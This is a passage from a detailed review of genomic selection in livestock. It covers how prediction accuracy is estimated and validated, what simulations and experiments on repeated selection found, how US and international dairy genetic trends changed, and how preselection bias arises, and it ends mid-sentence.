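Me is the largest uncertainty. Geneticists can calculate it in several ways from the effective population size, which is the number of breeding animals in an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. Pocrnic and colleagues estimated an effective population size of 149 in Holsteins, for which two common formulas give an Me of roughly 1,400 and 8,900. With 10,000 records and a heritability of 0.35, the predicted accuracy is then 0.85 or 0.53. *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits* compared the same two formulas with real results in Korean Hanwoo beef cattle, where the first predicted too high an accuracy and the second too low. Dekkers and colleagues therefore recommend estimating Me from the accuracy that a population's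 existing data achieve, then using that estimate to plan for other traits or larger data sets.

### Checking predictions against later records

Evaluators test a prediction by withholding all records after a cut-off date, fitting the prediction to the rest, and scoring animals that were too young to have records by then. They compare these scores with the withheld records. Pocrnic and colleagues cut their Holstein data off at 2009 and tested the predictions on 2,948 young bulls that had no recorded daughters before the cut-off and at least 30 afterwards. In *Single-step genomic BLUP (ssGBLUP) effectively models small cattle populations*, Curzon, Ezra and colleagues (2024) did the same kind of test with 141 Israeli bulls.

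The comparison must be corrected for noise in the later records. If predictions correlate at 0.30 with the animals' own records and the heritability is 0.25, the estimated accuracy is 0.30 / √0.25, or 0.60. Evaluators also regress later results on the predictions and check the slope. A slope of 0.8 means that animals predicted to differ by 100 kg differed by 80 kg on average, so the predictions exaggerated the merit of the best young animals. The comparison becomes less reliable once breeders have used the predictions to choose which bulls get daughters.

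Splitting the data at random is easier, but it puts siblings of the same age in both the training and test sets. Kinship then improves the predictions more than it would when a breeder uses them on a new generation.

### Known genes and more flexible models

Reading the whole genome, including the causal variants themselves, has improved predictions only slightly in cattle. Ben Zaabza and colleagues explain that animals within a breed share blocks of one to five million DNA letters, and a standard chip already tracks these blocks well. Sequencing adds many more variants in each block, but they nearly always occur together, so evaluators can't tell from the data which one matters. With large data sets, evaluators also have less need to know, because they can estimate the value of a whole block accurately. When Habier and colleagues added the true causal variants to GBLUP in simulations, its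 accuracy did not change in the population where linkage disequilibrium extended only over short distances, though their reference sets had at most about 2,000 animals. Ben Zaabza and colleagues suggest that researchers could still use sequencing to find likely causal variants and add a selected few to the evaluation, which might make predictions more stable.

Machine learning might also help by finding interactions between genes that an additive model misses. *Automated interpretable artificial intelligence genomic prediction with AIGP* (Genome Research, 2026) compared 12 machine-learning models with GBLUP and BayesR on 20 traits in pigs, chickens, horses and maize. GBLUP was not the best method for any trait. For 11 traits, a few detectable regions explained much of the heritability, and a machine-learning model came first in 10 of them. For the other nine, such regions explained little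 or nothing, and BayesR came first in eight.

This is good evidence that flexible models help with traits such as coat colour, which was one of those tested. It is weaker evidence about dairy breeding, because the comparison included no cattle and tested predictions on randomly chosen animals rather than later-born ones. It also compared 12 machine-learning models with only two conventional ones, so a machine-learning model was more likely to come first by luck. And the researchers scored each method on how well it predicted an animal's own performance, whereas breeders want to know what the animal will pass on. The two can differ because a cow's productivity may depend on a combination of genes that her calves don't inherit intact.

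### Predicting without finding causes

Marker effects are poor guides to biology even when their sum predicts well. Imagine a gene that adds 10 kg of milk, lying between two markers that animals almost always inherit together. One data set might give the markers effects of 5 kg each, and another 8 kg and 2 kg. The predictions would be nearly identical, but a geneticist looking for the gene would draw different conclusions, and editing either marker would not change milk yield. *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population*, a 2026 simulation study, found that breeding values estimated from different parts of the data stayed stable, while the estimated marker effects fluctuated and produced false signals.

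*Emerging issues in genomic selection* (Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) discusses how an analysis can detect nonexistent interactions between genes when markers track the genes imperfectly. In one set of simulations with purely additive genes, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them more than 28% of the time, and larger samples made the problem worse. Yet when markers are sparse, a model that includes these false interactions can predict better than the correct additive model, because the false terms make up for missing markers. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model describes the genetics correctly.

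Breeders use genetic correlations between traits to anticipate side effects. Misztal and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a correlation estimated from markers can be larger or smaller than the true one, or even have the opposite sign.

### Why individual rankings move

Farmers and breeding companies care about individual bulls, and a method that is accurate on average can be wrong about any one of them. At an accuracy of 0.84, the typical error in a breeding value is √(1 − 0.84²), or 0.54 genetic standard deviations. The estimates also change as new records arrive, so a top-ranked bull can lose his place even if he has had no new daughters.

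New records also changed predictions under pedigree evaluation, but mostly for the animals with new records and their close relatives. In a genomic evaluation, every DNA-tested animal has some measured relationship to every other, so one new record slightly changes the predictions for all of them. Misztal and colleagues write that these changes have caused a crisis of confidence in the industry. To measure them, they evaluated weight gain in American Angus cattle with the records available in July 2017 and again with those available in December. For DNA-tested animals with no new records of their own, predictions moved by an average of 2.4% of a genetic standard deviation in the genomic evaluation, compared with 2.0% in a pedigree evaluation. But the largest changes were smaller in the genomic evaluation, at 0.8 standard deviations compared with 2.

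Technical choices can also change the rankings. To save computing time, evaluators of very large populations base the inverse of G on a core group of animals. Changing that group without adding performance data moved predictions by 5% of a standard deviation on average and by as much as one standard deviation for some animals, although the two sets of predictions correlated above 0.99.

Misztal and colleagues suggest that companies sell semen from groups of bulls instead of promoting individuals. If errors were independent, the average prediction for ten bulls, each with an accuracy of 0.84, would have a typical error of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for a single bull. The benefit is smaller when the bulls are close relatives, because their predictions tend to be wrong in the same direction.

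## Simulations and controlled experiments on repeated selection

The accuracy formulas describe a single round of prediction, but breeders select in every generation, and each round changes the population for the next prediction. The effects of repeated selection are hard to isolate in national herds because feed, housing and management changed over the same years as the selection method. Starting several methods from the same animals and comparing the descendants gives a cleaner test. Geneticists have done this over many generations in computer simulations and over a few with live animals.

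### Fifty simulated generations

Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, simulated 50 generations of selection for one trait. In each generation, 100 males and 100 females mated in pairs and had ten offspring per pair, and the best fifth of the offspring became the next parents. About 2,000 genes affected the trait at the start, and new mutations kept adding variation. As well as choosing parents at random, the researchers tried four selection methods:

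- phenotypic selection, on the animal's own record alone
- pedigree selection, on a BLUP breeding value from pedigree and performance records, including the animal's own
- genomic selection with the animal's own record
- genomic selection without it, which is the position of a young dairy bull

They refitted the pedigree and genomic predictions in every generation, using records from the last three generations.

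They also varied how the genes worked. In the additive version, each copy of a variant adds a fixed amount. Dominance means that two copies of a variant need not have twice the effect of one. Epistasis means that a variant's effect depends on which variants the animal carries at other genes. The researchers copied the pattern of these interactions from yeast, where about 90% of the genes studied interact with at least one other. They ran each combination 20 times. The gains below are in genetic standard deviations of the starting population:

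| Method | Gain, additive | Gain, with dominance | Gain, with dominance and epistasis | Variance lost, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotypic | 27.3 | 26.8 | 20.9 | 60% |
| Pedigree | 27.0 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 79% |
| Genomic, no own record | 25.3 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 82% |
| Genomic, own record | 29.4 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 83% |

In the early generations, genomic selection with own records gained more than the other methods, whichever way the genes worked. With additive genes, its accuracy started at 0.83, compared with 0.62 for phenotypic selection. Its lead then shrank, and with epistasis, phenotypic selection overtook it after about 45 generations. Genomic selection without own records gained faster than phenotypic selection at first but ended with the smallest total gain in all three versions.

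Phenotypic selection finished only 3% ahead of genomic selection with own records, a gap of less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The gap disappeared when the researchers added dominance effects to the genomic model. They also compared the methods per generation, although breeders can turn over generations faster when they select on DNA. At the US Holstein rate of 2.2 years per generation, 45 generations would take about a century. The simulation is therefore more useful for understanding how each method uses up genetic variation than for choosing between them.

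### The Bulmer effect

Selection removed more than 20% of the simulated genetic variance in the first three generations. Much of this early loss came from the Bulmer effect, in which selection makes favourable variants at different genes less likely to occur together than chance would predict. Selected parents all have high merit, so a parent that lacks one favourable variant usually has others that make up for it.

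Misztal and colleagues illustrate this with two genes in an organism that has one copy of each. A and B are the good versions, and a and b the poor ones. The combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab are equally common at first. Organisms with one good version leave an average number of offspring, those with both leave a fraction s more, and those with neither leave a fraction s fewer. The association between the good versions is:

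(frequency of AB × frequency of ab) − (frequency of Ab × frequency of aB)

Before selection this is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0. After one round it is 0.25(1 + s) × 0.25(1 − s) − 0.25 × 0.25, which equals −s²/16.

If s is 0.4, AB rises to a frequency of 0.35, ab falls to 0.15, and the association becomes −0.01. If each good version adds one unit of merit, the variance in merit falls from 0.50 to 0.46. Half of this drop comes from A and B becoming more common, and the other half from the negative association. With 2,000 genes, selection barely changes the frequency of each good version in a generation, but the small negative associations across about two million pairs of genes add up.

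Recombination breaks up these associations, and much of the variance would therefore return if breeders stopped selecting. While selection continues, the variance settles at a lower level. Misztal and colleagues cite an analysis of Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep in which genetic variance fell by about 13% over 30 years, with 10 percentage points due to the Bulmer effect and 3 to growing relatedness. They also cite fruit-fly experiments from the 1970s in which suppressing recombination reduced the long-term response to selection.

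Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, calculated the size of the effect when breeders select on DNA. Let V be the variance of the genomic breeding values among the candidates, and V₀ its value before any selection. Choosing parents removes a share k of V. Half of what remains passes to the differences between families in the next generation, and the random sampling of each parent's genes adds ½V₀ within families:

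next V = ½V(1 − k) + ½V₀

Under repeated selection, the genetic variance V settles at V₀ / (1 + k), where V₀ is its starting value and k depends on the share of animals kept for breeding. Genetic gain per generation is proportional to the square root of V, so it falls to 1/√(1 + k) of its first-generation value. When breeders keep the best 5%, k is 0.86 and the gain falls by 27%, however accurate the predictions are.

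Phenotypic selection loses less gain than genomic selection. At a heritability of 0.25 and the same intensity, its gain falls by 14%. A DNA prediction captures only part of the genetic variation, but it measures that part exactly, so selection depletes it quickly. An animal's own record reflects all of its genes as well as chance environmental effects, so selection is spread more thinly across the genetic variation. Van Grevenhof and colleagues compared the two methods at the same starting accuracy of 0.5. After a few generations, accuracy settled at 0.47 for phenotypic selection and 0.39 for genomic selection, and phenotypic selection produced 18% more gain per generation.

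Pedigree BLUP loses the same 27% as genomic selection, so the Bulmer effect gives breeders who already used BLUP little reason to prefer it. The effect does make forecasts based on first-generation accuracy too high for both methods. The calculation assumes many genes with small effects, and it is only approximate when breeders refit the marker effects each generation.

### Variants lost for good

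By generation 50, most of the missing variance in the simulation was permanently lost because every animal carried the same variant of many genes, which geneticists call fixation. Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023) tracked individual genes in a second paper on the same simulations, *The long-term effects of genomic selection*. In the additive version of the simulation, phenotypic selection fixed the worse variant in 13% of the genes that varied at the start, genomic selection with own records in 21%, and pedigree selection in 23%.

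DNA predictions tend to underestimate the effects of rare variants. A variant with effect α and frequency p contributes 2p(1 − p)α² to the genetic variance, so at a frequency of 2% it contributes about a thirteenth as much as at 50%. Few reference animals carry a rare variant, and shrinkage pulls its estimated effect towards zero. If an animal performs well because of a rare variant, its own record reflects the benefit, but a prediction from markers may include almost none of it. Breeders can then lose the variant by chance before they have enough data to estimate its effect well.

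Poor variants can also spread because they sit near good ones, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Accurate selection can make a stretch of chromosome common so quickly that recombination has no time to separate the two. Wientjes and colleagues ran further simulations with random mating and the same effective population sizes. In the genomic population, the worse variant had become fixed in 21% of genes, whereas chance alone would have fixed it in 15.5%. They attribute the difference to hitchhiking. In the pedigree population, chance accounted for nearly all losses of the better variant. Pedigree selection favours whole families, which cut the effective population size to 47, compared with 83 for genomic selection with own records. Genomic selection also kept more genes variable and had slightly more potential for future gain than pedigree selection.

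A new mutation doesn't change the markers on its chromosome, so DNA prediction can't distinguish carriers from non-carriers until performance records reveal a difference. After 50 generations, phenotypic selection had kept the most useful variation from new mutations, and genomic selection without the animals' own performance records had kept the least.

Epistasis, or interaction between genes, made old records less informative because a variant's effect depends on how common other variants are, and selection keeps changing that. Wientjes and colleagues report that, in the last generation under genomic selection with own records, breeding values calculated from the true gene effects of three generations earlier had a correlation of only 0.87 with the current ones. Even a breeder who knew every gene's effect exactly would therefore have needed to update the prediction.

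These losses are larger than those in real herds. The simulated genome was about a third of the usual size for livestock, each gene probably had a larger effect than real genes do, and the simulation did not limit inbreeding. Real programmes also select on many traits. Wageningen University & Research's *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, a summary of the project, reports that a broad index spreads selection across the genome and limits the losses. Breeders could also give rare favourable variants extra weight, though this would somewhat reduce short-term gain.

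Simulation results depend on how researchers program genes to interact, and geneticists know little about how genes interact in livestock. Another simulation study, *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, found that most types of epistasis (interaction between genes) made genomic selection 4 to 46% less effective, but one type made it 16% more effective. Simulations are therefore more reliable evidence for the early advantage of genomic selection than for when another method would overtake it.

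### Side-by-side lines of laying hens

Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, compared the methods in a commercial line of brown-egg hens at the breeding company Hy-Line. They first simulated a genomic programme designed to double the yearly gain without raising yearly inbreeding. In the simulation, accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73 over four years, or eight generations, when they refitted the marker effects every generation, but fell to 0.34 when they kept the original effects.

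In the real experiment, the researchers split the line in two by randomly dividing each family of full siblings. In the pedigree line, they chose 60 males and 360 females per generation from about 4,000 candidates, after the females had performance records. In the genomic line, they chose 50 males and 150 females from 600 young candidates and mated them immediately. Once the hens had their own records, the researchers continued the line from the best 50 hens. This halved the generation interval to 28 weeks while still using performance to correct the early choices. Over three years, the genomic line went through four generations of selection and the pedigree line two.

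The researchers then raised birds from both lines together. The genomic line was ahead on most of the 16 traits in the index, and its gain was about twice as large for some of them, including egg weight and yolk weight. But the rate of saleable eggs per day of laying rose in the pedigree line and fell in the genomic line. The researchers had records of this trait when they selected the pedigree birds, but not when they selected the genomic ones. The genomic hens still laid more eggs in total, partly because they started laying at 141 days of age instead of 145. However, 5.7% of their eggs had defects, compared with 4.0% in the pedigree line.

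Inbreeding also did not go as planned. The average inbreeding coefficient, which is the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, rose from 0.018 to 0.041 in the genomic line and from 0.019 to 0.026 in the pedigree line. More than half of the genomic line's increase came in the last generation.

This experiment compared two whole breeding programmes, which differed in population size, speed and mating plan as well as in the use of DNA. Each programme had only one line, so chance may explain some of the differences between them.

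A second experiment repeated the comparison in three commercial lines of laying hens. *Genomic selection in egg-laying chickens* (Heidaritabar, 2016) reports that the gain in the selection index after two generations was 62%, 22% and 34% larger with genomic selection than with pedigree selection. These are gains in predicted merit, so they are weaker evidence than Wolc's measurements of birds raised together. But genomic selection did better in all three lines, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

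Heidaritabar also measured how the frequency of each marker changed. The genomic lines had only 15 fathers per generation, compared with at least 50 in the pedigree lines, so more random change was expected. To allow for this, it simulated the inheritance of variants through the actual pedigrees without selection. Under genomic selection, 70 regions of the genome still changed more than chance would easily explain, compared with 35 under pedigree selection, and no region was in both groups. Genomic selection seems to have concentrated on fewer parts of the genome and changed them faster, as it did in the Wientjes simulations.

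A review, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, projected from this experiment that yearly progress could increase by 500 to 600% if breeders produced two generations a year instead of one every two years. Wolc and colleagues had tried a cycle of about six months and found it impractical for a commercial programme. Some hens had not started laying by the time they were needed for breeding, and others laid eggs too small to hatch good chicks. Wolc and colleagues suggested mating young males chosen by DNA with older hens that already had records.

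### Selecting shrimp for survival

In a newer study, *Genomic selection for white spot syndrome virus resistance in whiteleg shrimp*, Lillehammer, Bangera and colleagues (2020) tested DNA predictions of disease resistance in farmed shrimp. They infected 1,459 shrimp with a virus that often kills within days, and used the survival records to estimate the effects of DNA markers on resistance. They scored breeding candidates on these effects, then bred one group from high-scoring parents, one from low-scoring parents and one from parents chosen without regard to score. After infection, 51% of the high group's offspring survived, compared with 38% of the random group's and 25% of the low group's. The high group's gain of 13 percentage points over the random group exceeded the predicted gain of about 7.5.

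The experiment shows that the predictions worked for at least one generation, but it had no pedigree-selected group for comparison. Some of the parents came from a line already known to be resistant, and others were crosses between that line and a susceptible one. In the first infection test, the purebred shrimp had a survival rate 19 percentage points higher than the crosses. Part of the gain may therefore have come from choosing parents with more resistant ancestry, which breeders could also have done using a pedigree.

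## National records of genetic gain

The experiments with hens and shrimp involved a few thousand animals and at most four rounds of selection. National dairy records follow tens of millions of cows over decades and show what breeders achieved by using DNA predictions commercially. These records have no control group, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from using the predictions.

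### Younger parents

The ages of the parents changed most visibly. Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit of US Dairy Cattle*, calculated average generation intervals from the records of more than 36 million Holstein females and 366,000 bulls. These are their results in years:

| Parents | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
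| Fathers of bulls | 6.8 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The interval for fathers of bulls fell by more than half because companies stopped waiting for daughters' records before breeding the next generation of bulls. The interval for fathers of cows fell less, probably because farmers could still buy frozen semen from older bulls with proven daughters. The interval for mothers of cows hardly changed, as Schaeffer had assumed in his forecast.

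The last column averages over years when the change was still under way. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the generation interval had already fallen from about 7 years to less than 2.5 for fathers of bulls, and from about 4 years to nearly 2.5 for mothers of bulls.

### Faster gain, trait by trait

Net merit, the US index of lifetime profit, rose by $40.33 a year among marketed Holstein bulls from 2005 to 2010 and by $79.20 a year from 2016 to 2020, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *The Effect of Genomics*. Shorter intervals explain only part of this. Ruiz-López and colleagues also report selection differentials, which measure how far the chosen parents' predicted merit exceeds the average of their group. Adding these up over the four groups of parents and dividing by the sum of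 the intervals gives the approximate gain in Holstein net merit:

- 2006–2010: $845 / 21.0 years = $40 a year
- 2011–2016: $1,290 / 14.9 years = $87 a year

Gain therefore rose by a factor of about 2.15. Shorter intervals contributed a factor of 1.4 and larger selection differentials a factor of 1.5. In Schaeffer's forecast, nearly all the improvement came from the intervals. The differential grew most for mothers of bulls, from $192 to $350. Before DNA testing, breeders had to choose these cows using the cows' own records and pedigrees, which are less accurate than a bull's progeny test.

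According to the abstract of the same paper, the amount by which the yearly gain for Holsteins increased each year rose from $1.8 to $21. This doesn't mean that the yearly gain itself became more than ten times as large.

For single traits, Norman, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Selection Changes in the United States Due to Genomics*, give the average PTAs of young Holstein bulls by the year they entered service. Bulls that entered in 2008 came from matings made before DNA predictions were available. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding publishes similar figures for cows whenever it resets the breed average against which it expresses PTAs. The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, reprinted the 2020 figures, and the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (2025) presented the newest ones. Converted to kilograms and to change per year, they show:

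| PTA | Bulls entering service, 2005–2008 | Bulls entering service, 2008–2013 | Cows born 2010–2015 | Cows born 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (kg) | 30 | 60 | 45 | 68 |
| Fat (kg) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Protein (kg) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Somatic cell score (lower is better) | −0.023 | −0.034 | −0.016 | −0.020 |
| Productive life (months) | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate (percentage points) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

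Somatic cell score is a sign of udder infection, and daughter pregnancy rate is the share of eligible cows that become pregnant in each 21-day cycle. Gains reach cows later than bulls because farmers must first buy the semen and raise the daughters. Gains in yield were still speeding up in the youngest cows. Fertility results were mixed: daughter pregnancy rate slipped between 2015 and 2020, while the conception rates of cows and heifers improved by 0.45 and 0.94 points. All of these figures predate the 2026 revision of the US fertility evaluations. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *April 2025: Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025) notes that the newest figures do not yet include adjustments for inbreeding.

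### Why traits with low heritability gained most

García-Ruiz and colleagues found that yearly gain rose by about 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein yield, but three- to fourfold for udder health, productive life and fertility, which all have low heritability. The contrast is partly because the earlier trends in these low-heritability traits were close to zero, so even a modest improvement is a large multiple of the old rate. The increase was smaller for Norman's young bulls, at 1.5 to 2.7 times, but it was measured from a different starting point.

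DNA also adds more information when heritability is low. The accuracy of a cow's own record is the square root of the trait's heritability, so it is 0.20 for a fertility trait with a heritability of 0.04 and 0.55 for milk yield with a heritability of 0.30. If a DNA prediction, which draws on thousands of other animals' records, raised these accuracies to 0.60 and 0.80 (for illustration), breeders could select cows three times as accurately for fertility but only about 1.5 times as accurately for milk.

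Breeders had also started to care more about these traits. US evaluators introduced productive life and somatic cell score in 1994, and breeders could select directly on daughter pregnancy rate from the early 2000s. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* dates the start of the recovery in fertility to the early 2000s, several years before DNA evaluations. DNA evaluations therefore did not cause the change of direction, though they helped breeders pursue the new goals faster.

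### Schaeffer's forecast and results abroad

Cole writes that two analyses of national data, by García-Ruiz and colleagues and by Guinan and colleagues, confirmed Schaeffer's prediction that genetic gain would double. Lactanet's *10 Years of Genomic Selection* reports similar results for Canada, where the yearly gain in the main index rose from 46 points before DNA selection to more than 120 points afterwards for young bulls entering service.

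To compare countries on a common scale, DairyNZ's *Dairy genetic trends benchmarking report 2022* divides each country's yearly gain by the genetic standard deviation of its own index. The average gain was 0.08 standard deviations a year in 2001–2005, 0.10 in 2006–2010, 0.18 in 2011–2015 and 0.24 in 2016–2020. Individual results for the last period ranged from 0.09 to 0.41.

Schaeffer's February 2006 calculation had given 0.195 for progeny testing and 0.758 for DNA selection, both of which were too optimistic. He assumed that companies would select as strictly as possible and use DNA-tested parents at one year old, and he ignored the genetic variance that selection uses up. That August he assumed longer generation intervals and forecast a doubling, which was much closer to the 2.4-fold increase between 2006–2010 and 2016–2020.

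He also forecast a 92% fall in the cost of proving bulls. Companies continued to test many bulls rather than take the full saving. Norman and colleagues counted 1,931 young bulls entering US service in 2013, compared with 2,142 in 2005, and companies still classed 58% of the 2013 bulls as progeny-test bulls.

In France, a faster turnover of generations came with less progress in each one. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found these changes among bulls:

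| Breed | Increase in yearly gain | Generation interval shortened by a factor of | Implied change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 50% | 1.7 | −12% |
| Normande | 71% | 1.9 | −10% |
| Holstein | 33% | 2.0 | −34% |

The last column divides the new yearly gain by the factor in the third column. The breeder's equation predicts a drop when companies replace accurate progeny tests with less accurate DNA predictions. The drop in Holsteins was large enough to cancel much of the benefit of halving the generation interval. French breeders had used marker-assisted selection since 2000, so DNA information already played a part in selection during the earlier period.

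### Pigs, poultry, beef cattle and sheep

Dairy cattle had an unusual amount to gain from genomic selection. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements in livestock breeding programs* cites their long reproductive cycle and breeders' reliance on daughters to measure a bull's main traits. Pigs and chickens can breed before they are a year old, and breeders can weigh both males and females directly, so genomic selection could do little to shorten the wait when selecting for growth.

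In these species, DNA data mainly improve accuracy for traits that breeders can't measure on a young candidate, such as litter size in a boar or meat quality in an animal they want to keep alive. If DNA data raised accuracy from 0.35 to 0.50 for litter size and from 0.65 to 0.70 for growth, with the generation interval unchanged, breeders selecting on each trait alone would gain 43% more in litter size but only 8% more in growth. In Heidaritabar's hens, DNA selection raised gain by 22 to 62% without shortening the generation interval, and Wolc and colleagues also halved the interval.

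Private companies own most commercial pig and poultry lines, so there is no public record of their progress as detailed as the one for US dairy cattle. Beef breeders can weigh a bull by the time he is a year old, and they have DNA-tested a much smaller share of their animals than dairy breeders have. Many beef bulls also mate naturally, which limits how many calves an outstanding bull can father. For sheep breeders, the cost of a test is also high relative to the value of a lamb. Cole gives the high value of individual dairy cattle as one reason DNA testing paid off for dairy breeders. Beef and sheep breeders should therefore expect smaller gains than dairy breeders, except in traits that are expensive or slow to measure.

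### What else changed after 2009

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of genomic selection from the effects of other changes in the same years. Breeders revised their selection indexes and used more embryo transfer, in which an outstanding cow's embryos are placed in other cows so that she can have many calves. Norman and colleagues report that the share of young bulls born from embryo transfer rose from 76% in 2008 to 89% in 2013. Farmers also bought more sexed semen, which produces mostly female calves, so they could breed replacements from fewer cows.

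Sexed semen probably explains little of the early acceleration. It should mainly let farmers select the mothers of cows more strictly, but the Holstein selection differential for those mothers rose only from $27 in 2006–2010 to $32 in 2011–2016. The effect of embryo transfer is harder to separate from that of DNA testing, since the two work well together. A company can produce ten full siblings from one outstanding mating, test them all and keep the best.

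Brown Swiss cattle offer a partial comparison group. Their breeders had access to the same reproductive technology and the same index, but their population was small, they tested far fewer animals, and the fathers of their bulls were still 5.9 years old on average in 2011–2016. Applying the earlier calculation to the data in Ruiz-López and colleagues gives these yearly gains in net merit:

| Period | Holstein | Jersey | Brown Swiss |
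|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | $21 | $23 | $10 |
| 2001–2005 | $27 | $24 | $16 |
| 2006–2010 | $40 | $32 | $23 |
| 2011–2016 | $87 | $58 | $28 |

Brown Swiss gain continued to rise by about $5 to $7 per period, while Holstein and Jersey gain accelerated sharply. This difference makes it unlikely that index changes or reproductive technology alone caused the acceleration. The comparison is not controlled, because Brown Swiss breeders also used some DNA testing, and a small breed allows less strict selection.

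Holstein genetic gain was already speeding up before most of the DNA-selected calves were born. If it had grown by another 50% after 2006–2010, as it had over the previous five years, it would have reached $60 rather than $87. Some of the earlier growth may come from how gain was measured. If Ruiz-López and colleagues scored every generation on a recent version of net merit, breeders from the 1990s would look less effective than they were, because they were selecting for a different mix of traits.

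The fall in fathers' ages is easier to attribute to genomic selection. Norman and colleagues found that the fathers of young bulls entering service in 2010 averaged 7.2 years old when those bulls were born, compared with 3.6 years for bulls entering service in 2013. Companies could have used younger parents decades earlier, but few trusted parent averages enough to do so.

### Genetic trends and actual yields

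Evaluators can't observe a genetic trend directly, so they calculate it with the same kind of model that breeders use to choose animals. An error in the model can therefore affect both which animals are chosen and how successful the selection appears. Norman and colleagues warned that early DNA-based PTAs had been too high and that evaluators had changed their methods to reduce the bias. Selection on DNA can also distort later trend estimates.

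Actual yields provide a check. *Impact on U.S. Dairy* gives the increase in yearly fat plus protein per Holstein cow in herds that take part in milk recording, here converted from pounds:

| Decade | Total increase (kg) | Attributed to genetics (kg) | Genetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 58 | 37 | 64% |
| 1980–1990 | 99 | 59 | 59% |
| 1990–2000 | 129 | 53 | 41% |
| 2000–2010 | 59 | 47 | 79% |
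| 2010–2020 | 126 | 99 | 79% |

The increase in actual yield roughly doubled between the last two decades, in line with the genetic estimate. But yields had grown just as fast in the 1990s, when better feeding and management contributed 76 kg, compared with 27 kg in the 2010s. Raw yields alone are therefore not enough to identify the effect of DNA selection. The genetic share is itself a model estimate, and evaluators subtract the genetic trend from the total to get the management share, so if the model overstates genetic gain, it understates the contribution of management by the same amount. Cole's figures for protein alone show a smaller shift toward genetics, which accounted for 60% of the increase over 55 years and 67% of the increase since 2009.

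Hutchins and Funes-Leal (2025) found in *After a Decade of Genomic Testing, Are Milk Yields Being Impacted?* that milk per US cow grew by 1.3% a year both before and after 2010. But over the same periods, growth in the predicted milk yield of bulls on the market rose from 2.53% to 4.26% a year.

These percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because bulls supply only half of a calf's genes and a bull's first daughters take about three years to give milk. Kilograms give a more informative comparison. PTA is half the breeding value, so the latest figures mean that the breeding values of Holstein cows rose by about 136 kg of milk a year between the 2015 and 2020 birth years, up from 89 kg a year over the previous five years. An average US cow gives roughly 10,900 kg a year, so the national increase of 1.3% is about 142 kg. The predicted genetic gain fits within that increase but leaves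 almost no room for gains from better management. The acceleration of 47 kg a year is only about 0.4% of yield, and a slowdown in management improvements could hide it. The comparison is rough, since the national average includes other breeds and the genetic figures use standardised yields.

Milk volume also measures only part of what breeders were trying to achieve. Most US dairy farmers are paid for fat and protein, and cows' PTAs rose faster for these than for volume.

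Hutchins and Funes-Leal suggest that the new bulls' daughters may do better on some farms than on others. From 2013, milk yields grew faster in states with small herds than in states with large ones. The genetic estimates also come from recorded herds, which contained about 44% of US dairy cows in 2022 and tend to be more productive than the rest. Hutchins and Funes-Leal doubt that heat stress is the explanation, because it would have had to worsen suddenly around 2010. Predictions for individual animals have been more accurate than the national average might suggest. Cole cites a 2024 study by Toghiani and colleagues, which used data from DNA-tested heifers and found that realised gains sometimes exceeded expectations.

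Comparing selected cows with unselected ones gives more direct evidence. The University of Minnesota has kept a herd of each under the same management since 1964. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that milk yield stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend, a 79% rise between 1964 and 2004. This is strong evidence that conventional selection worked, but the comparison covers only the years before breeders began using predictions from DNA to select animals.

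## Bias when the reference animals were themselves chosen by DNA

Since about 2009, breeders have used DNA to decide which young bulls to breed from, and the bulls they reject never have daughters with records. When an evaluation centre refits its prediction, it therefore uses data from animals that breeders chose partly with an earlier version of that prediction. If it treats these animals as a random sample, it misestimates some breeding values, an error geneticists call preselection bias.

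### How the bias arises

A calf's breeding value is the average of his parents' breeding values plus a deviation that depends on which half of each parent's genes he inherited. Pedigree evaluations assume that these deviations average zero among the bulls in the data. That was reasonable when companies chose young bulls by parent average, which is the same for full brothers.

Suppose a company DNA-tests large families of full brothers and keeps the top tenth of each. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the DNA predictions rank brothers with an accuracy of 0.7, the true breeding values of the brothers kept average 1.755 × 0.7 = 1.23 within-family standard deviations above the family mean. The standard deviation of breeding values among full brothers is about 0.71 times that of the whole population, so the brothers kept are 0.87 population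 genetic standard deviations better than their parents' average.

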